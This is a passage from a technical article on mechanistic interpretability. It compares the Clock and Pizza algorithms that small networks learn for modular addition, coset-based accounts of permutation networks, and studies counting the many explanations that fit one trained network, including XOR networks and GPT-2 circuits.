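with an error of at most about 0.17. Absolute values are easy for such a layer, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). In the example, the average is (−0.75, −0.433), so the first coordinate of the doubled vector comes out as 0.75 − 0.433 = 0.317. The same calculation on axes turned by 45° gives 0.612 for the second coordinate. The result points at 62.6° instead of 60°, which is still closest to the answer 2.

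Trained networks use more than these few units. Zhong and colleagues examined the weights of another network without attention, which had two hidden layers. Removing the second layer's ReLU left the network's accuracy at 100%, so only the first layer's nonlinearity mattered. For one of the circles, 44 units in the first layer doubled the angle. When the average pointed in direction t, their combined effect on one output coordinate was close to 8·cos(2t + 2), which varies with twice the original angle.

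Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explain how many units achieve this together. They retrained networks with constant attention and found that each hidden unit responds to the average along its own direction, φ, and affects the output along a direction close to 2φ. The units' directions are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so their sum approximates an integral:

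∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over the whole circle. Each unit contributes something like one rectangle under a curve. In their main network, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency.

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks to see how general this is. In 100 of them, every hidden unit had the same main frequency in its input and output. Those 100 networks had 358 circles in total, and the errors were below 10% for 82% of the circles. The explanation fits most of these networks.

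### What happens to opposite points

The Pizza fails when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. With p = 12, the pairs 10 + 4 and 11 + 5 both average to the centre, although the correct answers are 2 and 4, and every logit is zero. No two points are exactly opposite when p = 59, but for the pairs closest to opposite, the extra factor is only 0.027, so small errors can change the answer.

Several circles help because pairs of inputs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. Zhong and colleagues tested this with circle isolation, which keeps only some of the directions along which the embeddings vary most. Each pair of directions contains one circle. With one circle, Model A got 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b. With three circles, it got 91.4% right, though a footnote gives 99.7% for what seem to be the same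 three circles. Model B reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle didn't depend on the difference between the inputs.

Model A also had a second way to deal with opposite points. Each of its three main circles came with an accompanying one at twice the frequency, where points that were opposite on the main circle nearly coincide. With p = 12, 10 and 4 are at 300° and 120° on the main circle, but both are at 240° on the accompanying one. The network reverses the average of these two points, which gives 60° and the correct answer, 2. The formula is

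Q(accompanying) = −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w still refers to the main circle. For inputs that are close together, the first factor is negative and the accompanying circle favours wrong answers. For 8 + 6, it gives the correct answer a logit of −0.5, which the main circle's 0.866 outweighs.

By the end of training, removing the accompanying circles reduced Model A's accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%. They mattered more earlier in training. In another constant-attention network, removing one after 600 passes through the training data reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form early to correct the main ones, and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, later makes them mostly irrelevant.

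### Evidence that the two networks differ

Zhong and colleagues defined two measurements to classify networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how the logit for c responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. They calculate the logit's gradient with respect to each embedding, take the cosine similarity of the two gradients, and average this over 100 random choices of a, b and c. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two embeddings, so a small change to either has the same effect and the score is 100%.

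The second measurement, distance irrelevance, uses only the logits of correct answers. It is the average standard deviation of these logits within groups of input pairs that share the same difference a − b, divided by their standard deviation over all pairs. A perfect Pizza scores 0 because its correct logits depend only on the difference. According to Zhong and colleagues, Pizza networks typically score between 0 and 0.4 and Clock networks between 0.4 and 1.

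| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | constant | normal |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |
| Proposed algorithm | Pizza | Clock |

Model A's high gradient symmetricity is evidence against the Clock, which needs multiplication, but it can't establish that the network uses the Pizza. Constant attention adds the two tokens' vectors together before they reach the hidden layer. Apart from a direct path that lets one token's embedding bypass the attention heads, Model A's logits can depend only on that sum, so the gradients would be similar whatever the network learned.

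Model B also deviates from the Clock formula. If a network followed the formula exactly, its two gradients would differ in direction by the angle between a and b on the circle. Their cosine similarity would be 0.5 for 8 and 6, and would average zero over all pairs. Model B scores about a third, where 1 is perfect symmetry.

Distance irrelevance has a similar problem. A perfect Clock gives every correct answer the same logit, so both standard deviations are zero and the score is undefined. In a real network, a high score means only that the variation in the correct logits doesn't follow a − b. When Zhong and colleagues isolated Model B's circles, the correct logits varied with a + b instead, which the Clock formula doesn't predict. They suspect the last step of the algorithm is imprecise when only one circle is left.

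The closest match to a formula comes from Model A's three isolated circles. For each circle, Zhong and colleagues compared all 205,379 logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)), the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even if the logits followed the Pizza formula exactly. The 75% figure therefore doesn't mean that Model A is three quarters Clock.

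Yip and colleagues fitted the Clock and Pizza formulas to the logits of their main network, which also had constant attention. The Clock fitted the whole network's logits better, with an R² (the share of variance a fitted formula explains) of 0.98 against 0.86 for the Pizza. They then separated each ReLU into a linear part and an absolute value, using ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2. For the logits that came from the absolute values alone, the Pizza fitted better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for the Clock.

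The difference comes from smaller signals in the hidden units, at twice their main frequency. Yip and colleagues showed that these add a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)), the formula for an accompanying circle. This term is largest where the Pizza's own logits are weakest, so the total depends much less on a − b. Weight decay may explain why this effect was so much stronger than in Model A. Zhong and colleagues set weight decay to 2, while Yip and colleagues set it to 0.01, and the lower value would have done less to remove the extra signals.

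A network can therefore have Clock-like logits without doing the Clock's multiplication. This is a problem for Zhong and colleagues' classification, because the algorithms are supposed to differ in their intermediate steps, which logits may not reveal, yet they define the Pizza by its logit pattern rather than by the circuit that produces it. They chose this definition because many different circuits can produce the pattern. They proved that if a network combines the sines and cosines of a and b linearly and treats the two inputs alike, the result always contains the factor cos(w(a − b)/2). *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) later argued that the Clock and Pizza networks share one algorithm.

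### Moving between the two

Models A and B are the two extremes of a continuous range. The attention rate, α, connects them by replacing each head's matrix of attention weights, M, with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a matrix of ones. At α = 1, attention is normal, and at α = 0 it is constant. Zhong and colleagues trained one set of one-layer networks with an embedding width of 128 and a random α between 0 and 1. For a second set, they also varied the width between 32 and 512.

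Among the networks with circular embeddings, low attention rates mostly produced Pizzas and high ones mostly produced Clocks. The attention rate α at which Pizzas gave way to Clocks increased with width, along an almost straight boundary. This boundary was fitted with logistic regression, which in its basic form can produce only straight lines, so its straightness is weaker evidence than how cleanly the runs fall on either side. The classification rule counted a distance irrelevance of up to 0.6 as Pizza-like, which is above the typical maximum of 0.4.

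Zhong and colleagues explain the effect of width by noting that an attention weight is a single number at any width, while the linear layers can do more as their vectors get longer. If this is right, a wide enough network should learn the Pizza even with normal attention. After several attempts at a width of 1,024, they obtained a network with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Constant attention is therefore not necessary for the Pizza, though one success after several attempts doesn't show how often this happens.

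Some networks near the boundary had intermediate scores. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these networks could be hybrids, with some circles running the Clock and others the Pizza. This would resemble the four-unit XOR network, which used two algorithms at once when s was between 0 and 1. A hybrid is clearly possible, because each circle adds its own logits to the total. Intermediate averages can't confirm it, though, because a network whose circles all behave in an intermediate way could get the same scores. Isolating the circles one at a time would help to distinguish the two cases.

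The algorithm may also change during training. In a network with normal attention, Zhong and colleagues saw a Pizza-like logit pattern early on, which gradually disappeared. This suggests that a network can move from one region of the phase space to another, although an early network makes many errors, so its parameter settings aren't yet among those that solve the task.

The boundary appeared again when Zhong and colleagues used GeLU, a smoother activation function, gave the two inputs separate embeddings, or added an equals sign to the input. Changing how the embeddings entered the network made a bigger difference in simple networks with one hidden layer and no attention. Networks that received the two embeddings joined end to end had much higher distance irrelevance, and were more likely to have non-circular embeddings, than those that received them added together. After circle isolation,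 the logits of one such network with joined embeddings resembled the Clock's but didn't quite match them, so removing attention is not enough to produce a Pizza.

### Networks that fit neither description

The chart of Clocks and Pizzas leaves out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. They included only networks with circular embeddings, which they identified using a score called circularity. The score measures how closely the embedding values follow a single wave along each of the four directions in which the embeddings vary most. The cut-off was 99.5%, and Models A and B both scored about 99.8%.

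| Layers | Share of networks with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

The networks without circular embeddings solved the task just as well as those on the chart. The Clock and the Pizza, as Zhong and colleagues describe them, both require circular embeddings, so they account for at most about a third of the one-layer solutions and roughly a tenth of the deeper ones. In one of the other networks, the main direction arranged the numbers along something like a line, and in another the embeddings formed a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left identifying these networks' algorithms for future work.

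These percentages probably overstate how much the other solutions differ from the two named algorithms. The cut-off is strict, so noise in one direction can make a network fail it even if the network still computes mostly with circles. Zhong and colleagues report that low distance irrelevance and high gradient symmetricity, their two signs of the Pizza, also appeared among the non-circular networks. The percentages also depend on the widths and attention rates the researchers sampled, so they don't show what a typical transformer would learn.

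## Are the Clock and the Pizza two algorithms or one?

The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Many interpretability researchers hope it is true, since reverse engineering one network would then help explain others. Zhong and colleagues' results seemed to count against it, because the Clock and the Pizza appeared in nearly identical networks trained on the same sums. In two 2025 papers, overlapping groups of researchers argue that these networks have much more in common than those results suggested.

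*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general procedure that covers the Clock, the Pizza and networks without attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues claim, more specifically, that the Clock and Pizza networks have the same geometric shape in their hidden layers.

### Adding by remainders

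The general procedure is a loose version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem applies when a modulus is a product of whole numbers that share no factors, such as 12 = 3 × 4. A number from 0 to 11 is then fully determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4, so we can compute 8 + 6 as follows:

1. Divide by 3. The remainders of 8 and 6 are 2 and 0, which add up to 2. The answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11.
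2. Divide by 4. The remainders are 0 and 2, which again add up to 2. The answer must be 2, 6 or 10.
3. Only 2 is on both lists.

Each list is a coset, here a set of numbers with the same remainder. Circles can pick out these cosets. At frequency 4, consecutive numbers are 120° apart, so 2, 5, 8 and 11 all land on the same point. At frequency 3, they are 90° apart, so 2, 6 and 10 share a point. If we add the logits from these two circles, the correct answer gets 2 and no other answer gets more than 1.

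This exact method needs a modulus with factors, but 59 and 113 are prime, so no two numbers share a point on a circle. Even when the modulus had factors, McCracken and colleagues found that networks used both frequencies that divide it and frequencies that don't, and the neurons behaved much the same for both. They therefore replaced cosets with approximate cosets, which are runs of neighbouring points on a circle.

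For example, one of the circles in Zhong and colleagues' Model A has frequency 15. Since 15 × 4 = 60, which is one more than 59, numbers that differ by 4 are neighbours on this circle, about 6° apart. The numbers 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 therefore form an approximate coset around 10. A neuron on this circle that activates strongly at one number also activates strongly at the numbers 4 above and below it.

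The step between neighbours, 4 in this case, is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by the frequency in modular arithmetic. If the frequency and the modulus share a factor, we divide both by it first. Remapping the inputs this way makes neurons with different frequencies comparable. The neuron's values jump up and down when plotted against the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, but follow a single smooth wave when plotted against 0, 4, 8, 12 and so on. The remapped task is still modular addition because 4a + 4b = 4(a + b). After remapping, neurons from a Clock network, a Pizza network and a network without attention look almost the same.

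In the resulting template, a network uses a few frequencies and, for each one, has wave-shaped neurons whose phases (the positions of their peaks) correspond to different approximate cosets containing the answer. The neurons for each frequency narrow the answer down to a run of neighbours on a circle, and the runs from different circles overlap at the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues call this an abstract algorithm because it doesn't specify how the network computes each wave. They compare it to breadth-first search, which a programmer can implement using different data structures.

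### How many frequencies are enough?

McCracken and colleagues estimate how many randomly chosen frequencies a network needs. Suppose there are m circles of equal weight, so that the correct answer's logit is m. With probability at least ρ, it exceeds every other logit by more than δm if

m > (2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. With ρ = 1/2 and δ ≈ 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln n, which is about 4.1 for n = 59 and 4.7 for n = 113. Nanda and colleagues' main network, with modulus 113, used five frequencies. The exact theorem has the same kind of growth, because n has at most log₂ n prime factors.

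The proof replaces each cosine with the first terms of its series. This approximation overstates the gap between right and wrong answers when the angles are large, so the formula is an estimate, not a guarantee.

In experiments with moduli up to 4,999, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, but McCracken and colleagues changed the training settings along with the modulus. In the networks without attention, they reduced weight decay ten-thousandfold from the smallest modulus to the largest and made the hidden layer wider. They report that training settings can affect the number of frequencies, so the modulus may not explain all of the growth.

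One clear exception is a network with one hidden layer and no embedding, which receives each number as a list of zeros with a single 1. It learns about n/2 frequencies, or 29 for n = 59. Adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number to a handful. McCracken and colleagues don't know why, and they ask whether they and earlier researchers have missed something the networks learn.

### The same disc in both networks

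Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded Model A and Model B, the Pizza and Clock networks that Zhong and colleagues had saved. They grouped the hidden neurons by frequency and recorded their values before ReLU for all 3,481 input pairs. In one group from each model, two directions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the input pairs formed a filled disc when plotted along them.

We would expect the Pizza to produce a disc, since the average of two points on a circle can be anywhere inside it. If attention had already added the angles, as in the Clock, the points would lie only on the circle.

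Networks that add the two embeddings and have no attention also form a disc. Networks that join the embeddings end to end form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The torus spans four directions, each with about 25% of the variance, and represents a's position on one circle and b's on another.

A theorem explains both shapes. It assumes that every neuron in a group has the form

cos(θa + φL) + cos(θb + φR),

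where θa and θb are the positions of a and b on the circle, and φL and φR are the neuron's phases for the two inputs. It also assumes that the two phases have the same distribution and vary over a continuous range. If φL and φR are equal in every neuron, we can call them both φ and rewrite the formula as

cos φ · (cos θa + cos θb) − sin φ · (sin θa + sin θb).

Every neuron then depends only on the two sums in brackets, which are the coordinates of a point in the disc. Otherwise, the neurons depend on all four sines and cosines separately, which gives the torus.

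Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues remark that the Clock's representation cannot occur under these assumptions. This follows almost immediately from the assumed form, because the Clock needs cos(θa + θb), and no sum of a wave in a and a wave in b equals that. The remark therefore applies to real neurons only if they have the assumed form. Most seem to come close, but the paper's appendix reports that in networks with normal attention, some hidden-layer neurons also contain a cos(θa + θb) term, so attention does a little of the Clock's multiplication.

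The theorem also treats the phases as either equal or not, but in trained networks they are nearly equal. If a neuron's two phases differ by an angle g, a fraction sin²(g/2) of its variance lies outside the disc. Two directions can explain more than 99% of the variance only if the typical difference is below about 11.5°, which is less than two steps around a circle of 59 points.

To see how common each shape is, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained many more networks. An appendix gives 703 networks of each of the four kinds, but the main text seems to give 703 as the total. For each neuron, they found the pair of inputs, a and b, that activated it most. If the neuron's phases are equal, a and b should be equal too. This was true in the networks that add embeddings and nearly true in both kinds of transformer, but the pairs were widely scattered in the networks that join embeddings. A standard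 measure of the distance between distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.03 between the two kinds of transformer and at least 0.17 between either of them and the networks that join embeddings.

They also looked for holes in the shapes formed by 100 networks of each kind at each depth from one to three hidden layers. A disc has no hole, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a hollow interior. In the first layer, both kinds of transformer mostly had discs, and the networks with joined embeddings had tori. In later layers, the shapes tended towards a circle.

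### What the disc leaves unexplained

If Models A and B have the same disc, it is unclear why Zhong and colleagues' two measurements separated them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues calculated both measurements for their own networks, and argue that they mainly detect whether a neuron's two phases differ. The two kinds of transformer had overlapping values, so neither measurement always distinguished them.

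But gradient symmetricity still separated the two kinds of transformer well. On the same measure of distance, they were 0.78 apart for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 apart for distance irrelevance. The paper's table classes 0.78 as a very strong difference, which doesn't fit its conclusion that the two are "very close to each other under all metrics".

The disc and the gradients may describe different things. The disc covers only the 3,481 input pairs the network can receive, while a gradient also measures how the network responds to changes in the embeddings that no real input produces. Two networks can agree on all real inputs and still differ elsewhere, as the XOR networks did at x = y = 0.5.

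Relying on a 99% share of variance has another problem. The Clock and the Pizza differ most when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, where the disc provides very little signal. For the most nearly opposite pairs with p = 59, the signal is about 4% of its typical size. Variance depends on the square of size, so a leftover component with 1% of the variance would typically be about 10% of the disc signal's typical size. It could therefore determine the answer in the cases where a pure Pizza fails.

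Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that something like this may happen. When they isolated a single circle in Model B, the model did as well on nearly opposite pairs as on any others. A direct test would be to remove everything outside the disc from Model B and measure its accuracy on nearly opposite pairs.

The distinction is also still useful for describing logits. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) examines networks trained with several learning rules at modulus 31. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run. Adding Pizza terms to a Clock-like description of the logits raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits. A shared first layer would not make these logits more like the Pizza's.

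McCracken and colleagues also offer an explanation for the non-circular embeddings that Zhong and colleagues left for future work. Plotting one direction of the embeddings against another gives a circle if both directions belong to the same circle, and a looping curve if they belong to circles with different frequencies. This accounts for the non-circular plots, but probably not for every network that Zhong and colleagues excluded. Their circularity score tests each direction separately, so two clean waves with different frequencies would still pass. A network fails only if some direction isn't a clean wave, perhaps because it mixes two circles of similar size.

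### The same dispute over permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each combination. Another group, S5, consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on S5 and several other groups. They concluded that the networks use a generalised Clock:

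1. Turn a and b into matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b). These matrices form a representation of the group, which means that multiplying them matches combining the elements.
2. Multiply the matrices to get ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of c and add up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when c = ab.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the total is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the Clock's logit. In the main S5 network, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and discarding the rest reduced the test loss by 70%.

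However, the networks used different representations across 50 training runs. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguish two forms of universality. In the strong form, all networks trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. In the weak form, they share underlying principles, but the details of each network are somewhat arbitrary. The results supported only the weak form.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 128 networks trained on S5 and reached a different conclusion. It found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. Almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some smaller group within S5.

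Suppose a neuron checks whether the combined rearrangement moves object 1 to place 5. The first rearrangement moves object 1 to some place j, and the second moves whatever is in some place k to place 5. Together they move object 1 to place 5 exactly when j = k. The neuron can give the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtract the value for k from the value for j. A match gives zero, but ReLU also turns negative differences into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. The two neurons together compute the absolute difference. There are 25 such checks, one for each pairing of an object with a place, and their results identify the combined rearrangement.

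This account predicts that a trained network should improve if we replace ReLU with the absolute value, because each neuron can then do the work of two. When Stander and colleagues tried this, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, with accuracy at 100%. An explanation based on matrix multiplication gives no reason to expect this improvement. The researchers also removed every neuron that didn't fit the coset pattern, which left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks.

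The logits can't settle the dispute. For the four-dimensional representation that Chughtai and colleagues' networks used most often, the total in step 3 equals the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. A network that counts these matches therefore produces the same pattern of logits as one that multiplies matrices.

The two accounts can also give different numbers of circuits. Stander and colleagues found that neurons for one type of subgroup, the symmetries of a pentagon, concentrated on one representation in some runs and on another in others. These count as two circuits if classified by representation, but as one if classified by coset.

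*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) connects the two accounts through finite sets of vectors that a representation's matrices rearrange. The four-dimensional representation has a set of five such vectors, and rearranging the five objects rearranges these vectors in the same way. A neuron that responds only to where the matrix sends one of these vectors can therefore take only five values, depending on where the corresponding object goes. So a coset neuron contains part of a representation. McCracken and colleagues similarly find that the embeddings in modular addition contain projections of rotation matrices instead of whole matrices.

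The sizes of these sets may also explain a result that puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The networks learned one of S5's two four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. The smallest set for the more common one has 5 vectors, while the smallest set for the other has 10. The six-dimensional representation needs 20, and no network learned it in 50 runs. But the two five-dimensional representations appeared about equally often even though they need 6 and 12 vectors, so set size isn't the whole explanation.

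This connection reconciles the two descriptions of how the networks encode their inputs, but not of what they do next, because checking whether two values match is a different operation from multiplying matrices. Both vocabularies remain in use. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), for example, still describes such networks in terms of representations. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that the approximate-coset description will apply to every group, but they tested only modular addition and relied on work by Stander and colleagues for permutations.

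### What decides the count?

If an algorithm is a set of equivalent programs, as Yanofsky proposed, then whether the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms or one depends on how we define equivalence. The evidence above is consistent with several definitions.

| What has to match | Models A and B | Either model and a network with joined embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Response to small changes in the embeddings | different | different |
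| Main shape of the first hidden layer's values | same (disc) | different (disc, torus) |
| The approximate remainder template | same | same |
| Predicted answers | same | same |

The last row compares only functions, but each of the others has some claim to be the right standard for algorithms.

The standard for calling the Clock and the Pizza one algorithm differs between the two 2025 papers. McCracken and colleagues accept that the two may be very different circuits, but argue that both implement one template. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the circuits themselves are alike, because both contain the disc. To include the torus as well, they say that all the networks carry out the same map from a torus to a circle, through different intermediate shapes. But this map takes the positions of a and b and returns the position of a + b, which is modular addition expressed as geometry.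 Computing it therefore shows that the networks share a function, while their algorithms differ in the intermediate shapes.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich doubted that any single equivalence relation could capture sameness of algorithm, and these networks illustrate one reason for doubt. Zhong and colleagues' attention rate varies smoothly from constant attention to normal attention. Two networks with attention rates of 0.50 and 0.51 will usually be so similar that it would be strange to say they run different algorithms. But if A is equivalent to B and B is equivalent to C, then A is equivalent to C, so a chain of such small steps would make the two ends of the range equivalent too. The only way to avoid this is to put a boundary somewhere between two almost identical networks.

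The best choice also depends on what the description is for. Predicting which sums Model A gets wrong after losing most of its circles requires the Pizza, because the remainder template doesn't cover opposite points. The template is more useful to someone about to examine an unfamiliar modular addition network, who would know from it to look for a handful of frequencies. Both descriptions can be true of one network, just as both versions of Euclid's algorithm can be true of one program. But the claim that Model B adds angles through attention competes with the claim that it adds vectors, and an experiment could show that one of them is wrong.

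### Could the shared template have failed?

Part of this template is vague enough to fit very different networks. An approximate coset can be a run of neighbours of almost any length. Consider a network that adds a and b as ordinary numbers and subtracts 59 if the total is 59 or more. It might contain the neuron ReLU(a + b − 58), which is above zero when the subtraction is needed. If b is 10, the neuron is active for every a from 49 to 58. These values are neighbours on the circle with frequency 1, so they form an approximate coset, even though the network doesn't use circles. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any wave-shaped neuron satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets.

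The claim that the neurons are wave-shaped is more informative, because the task doesn't require smooth waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a wide enough network of cosine-shaped neurons with random phases almost certainly gives correct answers. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that square waves, which jump between two values, would work too. Training could also have produced the ordinary addition described above, or a table of memorised answers.

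McCracken and colleagues tested the claim by replacing every neuron in the first layer with the best-fitting wave. They tested ten networks for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, across a wide range of both, and accuracy stayed at 100% in most cases. In the later layers of transformers, they also needed terms of the form cos(θa + θb).

The waves may result as much from training as from the task. In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) compare a circle with the arrangement that spreads the possible answers as far apart as it can, which needs one dimension fewer than the number of answers. They calculate that the wider arrangement improves the loss by only a limited amount, while the circle's advantage under weight decay grows with the number of answers. Their analysis covers a single circle, but trained networks usually have several. If the analysis is right,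 networks trained without weight decay or some similar pressure might not share this geometry.

Some of the other evidence is weaker because McCracken and colleagues would have accepted either result. With modulus 66, networks preferred frequencies that give exact cosets, and the researchers cite this as strong evidence that networks attempt something like the exact theorem. With modulus 91 (7 × 13), the researchers found no such preference in 100,000 runs, and they cite that as strong evidence that networks learn the same thing whether or not the modulus is prime.

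A better test is which frequencies appear together. With modulus 91, networks that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned 1 or 4. The exact theorem requires divisors that share no factors, and circles with closely related frequencies tend to give high scores to some of the same wrong answers. Such combinations should therefore be less common if a network's circles have to complement each other, but not if the frequencies are independent.

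The disc in Model B was also a real test of the template, since the Clock gave reason to expect a different result. But the template, at least as McCracken and colleagues state it, doesn't fit the network with one hidden layer and no embedding. That network solves the same task with wave-shaped neurons, but it uses about n/2 frequencies, while the template allows only a number that grows with log n. If we treat the network as an exception, the algorithm isn't universal even for modular addition. We could instead drop the limit on frequencies, but then the template would require little more than wave-shaped neurons.

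## How many explanations fit one trained network?

So far, we have asked how many parameter settings can run one algorithm. We can also fix the parameters and count the explanations that pass the usual tests. If several pass, a researcher who finds one of them hasn't necessarily learned how the network works.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted explanations for networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They asked whether explanations are identifiable. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine a single value for each of its parameters. Similarly, explanations are identifiable under a set of criteria if exactly one explanation meets all of them.

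### Two ways to search

An explanation in this sense consists of an algorithm and its location in the network. Researchers can start with either.

In the circuit-first strategy, the researcher first looks for a circuit that gives the same answers as the whole network, and judges it by the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the answers differ. The researcher then interprets the circuit by assigning each unit a variable, such as "x or y is 1". The interpretation is consistent if each unit's variable follows from the variables of the units that feed into it, in the way the algorithm specifies.

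The algorithm-first strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for units whose values could represent its variables. The test is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), which has to be 100% for every variable.

Two explanations of a network don't conflict if one is just a more detailed version of the other, as with the two descriptions of XOR network A. Méloux and colleagues therefore look for incompatible explanations. Two explanations are incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network by the same strategy, but propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

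### Every explanation of an XOR network

Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. They ran every possible circuit with all other units and connections removed, and found 85 that made no errors. They looked for ways to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate. The circuits had 535.8 consistent interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

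The algorithm-first search covered only two candidate formulas for XOR. It found 159 matches with an IIA of 100% between the formulas' variables and groups of units, not counting those already covered by a more general match. Both formulas had such matches. So neither strategy identified a single algorithm or a single location.

The paper's appendix lists all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. Some of them divide a unit's values at different thresholds, which helps explain why there are so many. In network A, for instance, h1 counts the ones in the input, so a threshold between 0 and 1 makes it an OR unit, and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an AND unit.

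Other interpretations use the same thresholds and differ only in their labels. For example, one labels a unit "NAND" (not both inputs are 1) and another labels it "NAND or NOR", where NOR means that neither input is 1. The labels agree on every input, because if neither input is 1, they can't both be 1. If we count interpretations with the same thresholds as one, there are six instead of 24. An interchange intervention could distinguish some of the labels by making NOR true while NAND is false, which no ordinary input does, but the circuit-first strategy doesn't use these interventions.

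The algorithm-first results for this network contain similar duplicates. Of 56 candidate formulas, four had perfect matches. One is "OR and not AND", and another is its logical equivalent, "not (AND or NOR)", which matches the same units with true and false swapped. The other two just check OR a second time. All four are versions of network A's algorithm, and none resembles network B's "x and not y, or y and not x".

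The location is still ambiguous because two units in the first layer both work as OR, and either can fill that role in the formula. But the totals are much too high as a count of the procedures a person would call different, because they include labelled explanations that the criteria fail to separate.

### Width, extra tasks and a digit classifier

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks of different widths, trained on various logic gates. The table gives the median number of explanations per network.

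| Strategy | Two units per hidden layer | Five units per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm-first | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. The circuit-first figures are underestimates, because the search considered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match under the algorithm-first strategy, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

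Wider networks have more explanations because their spare units can duplicate each other's roles or be included in a circuit without affecting its answers. In networks with three units per hidden layer, training on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations up to four gates, with no significant change after that. Language models are much wider than these networks but also learn many more tasks, so it isn't clear from these experiments which effect would dominate.

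The researchers stopped training at losses ranging from 0.1 to 0.000001, and even the strictest cut-offs only modestly reduced the number of matching algorithms.

Their largest example is a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. It has early layers of 128 units each, then three layers of three units and a single output. They searched only the part after the first three-unit layer and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced its answers. Combining any of these with the intact early layers gives a circuit for the whole network, which therefore has at least 3,209. This shows that a larger network can have the same problem. It doesn't show that the problem grows with scale, because the part they searched is about as small as the XOR networks.

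### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Nobody can check every circuit in a language model, so in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to find several very different circuits for the same task. They mainly studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". An answer counts as correct if "Mary" gets a higher probability than "John", so random guessing scores 50%. The researchers kept only prompts that the full model answers correctly.

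Each component of GPT-2 adds its output to a running total that later components read, so the network's graph has connections (edges) from each component to later ones, about 32,500 in all. Chen and colleagues used an existing method that gives each edge e an adjustable score, l_e, and converts it to a number σ(l_e) between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts the scores while GPT-2's own weights stay fixed. At the end, the edges with high scores form the circuit, and all other edges carry zero.

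The search aims for circuits that answer correctly and have few edges, and whose removal makes the rest of the network fail. To get a second circuit that differs from the first, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for reusing edges:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) · Σ σ(l_e), summed over the edges e in the first circuit,

where |E| is the total number of edges. Raising the score of an edge that the first circuit already uses now increases the loss, so the search prefers other edges if they work as well.

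| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
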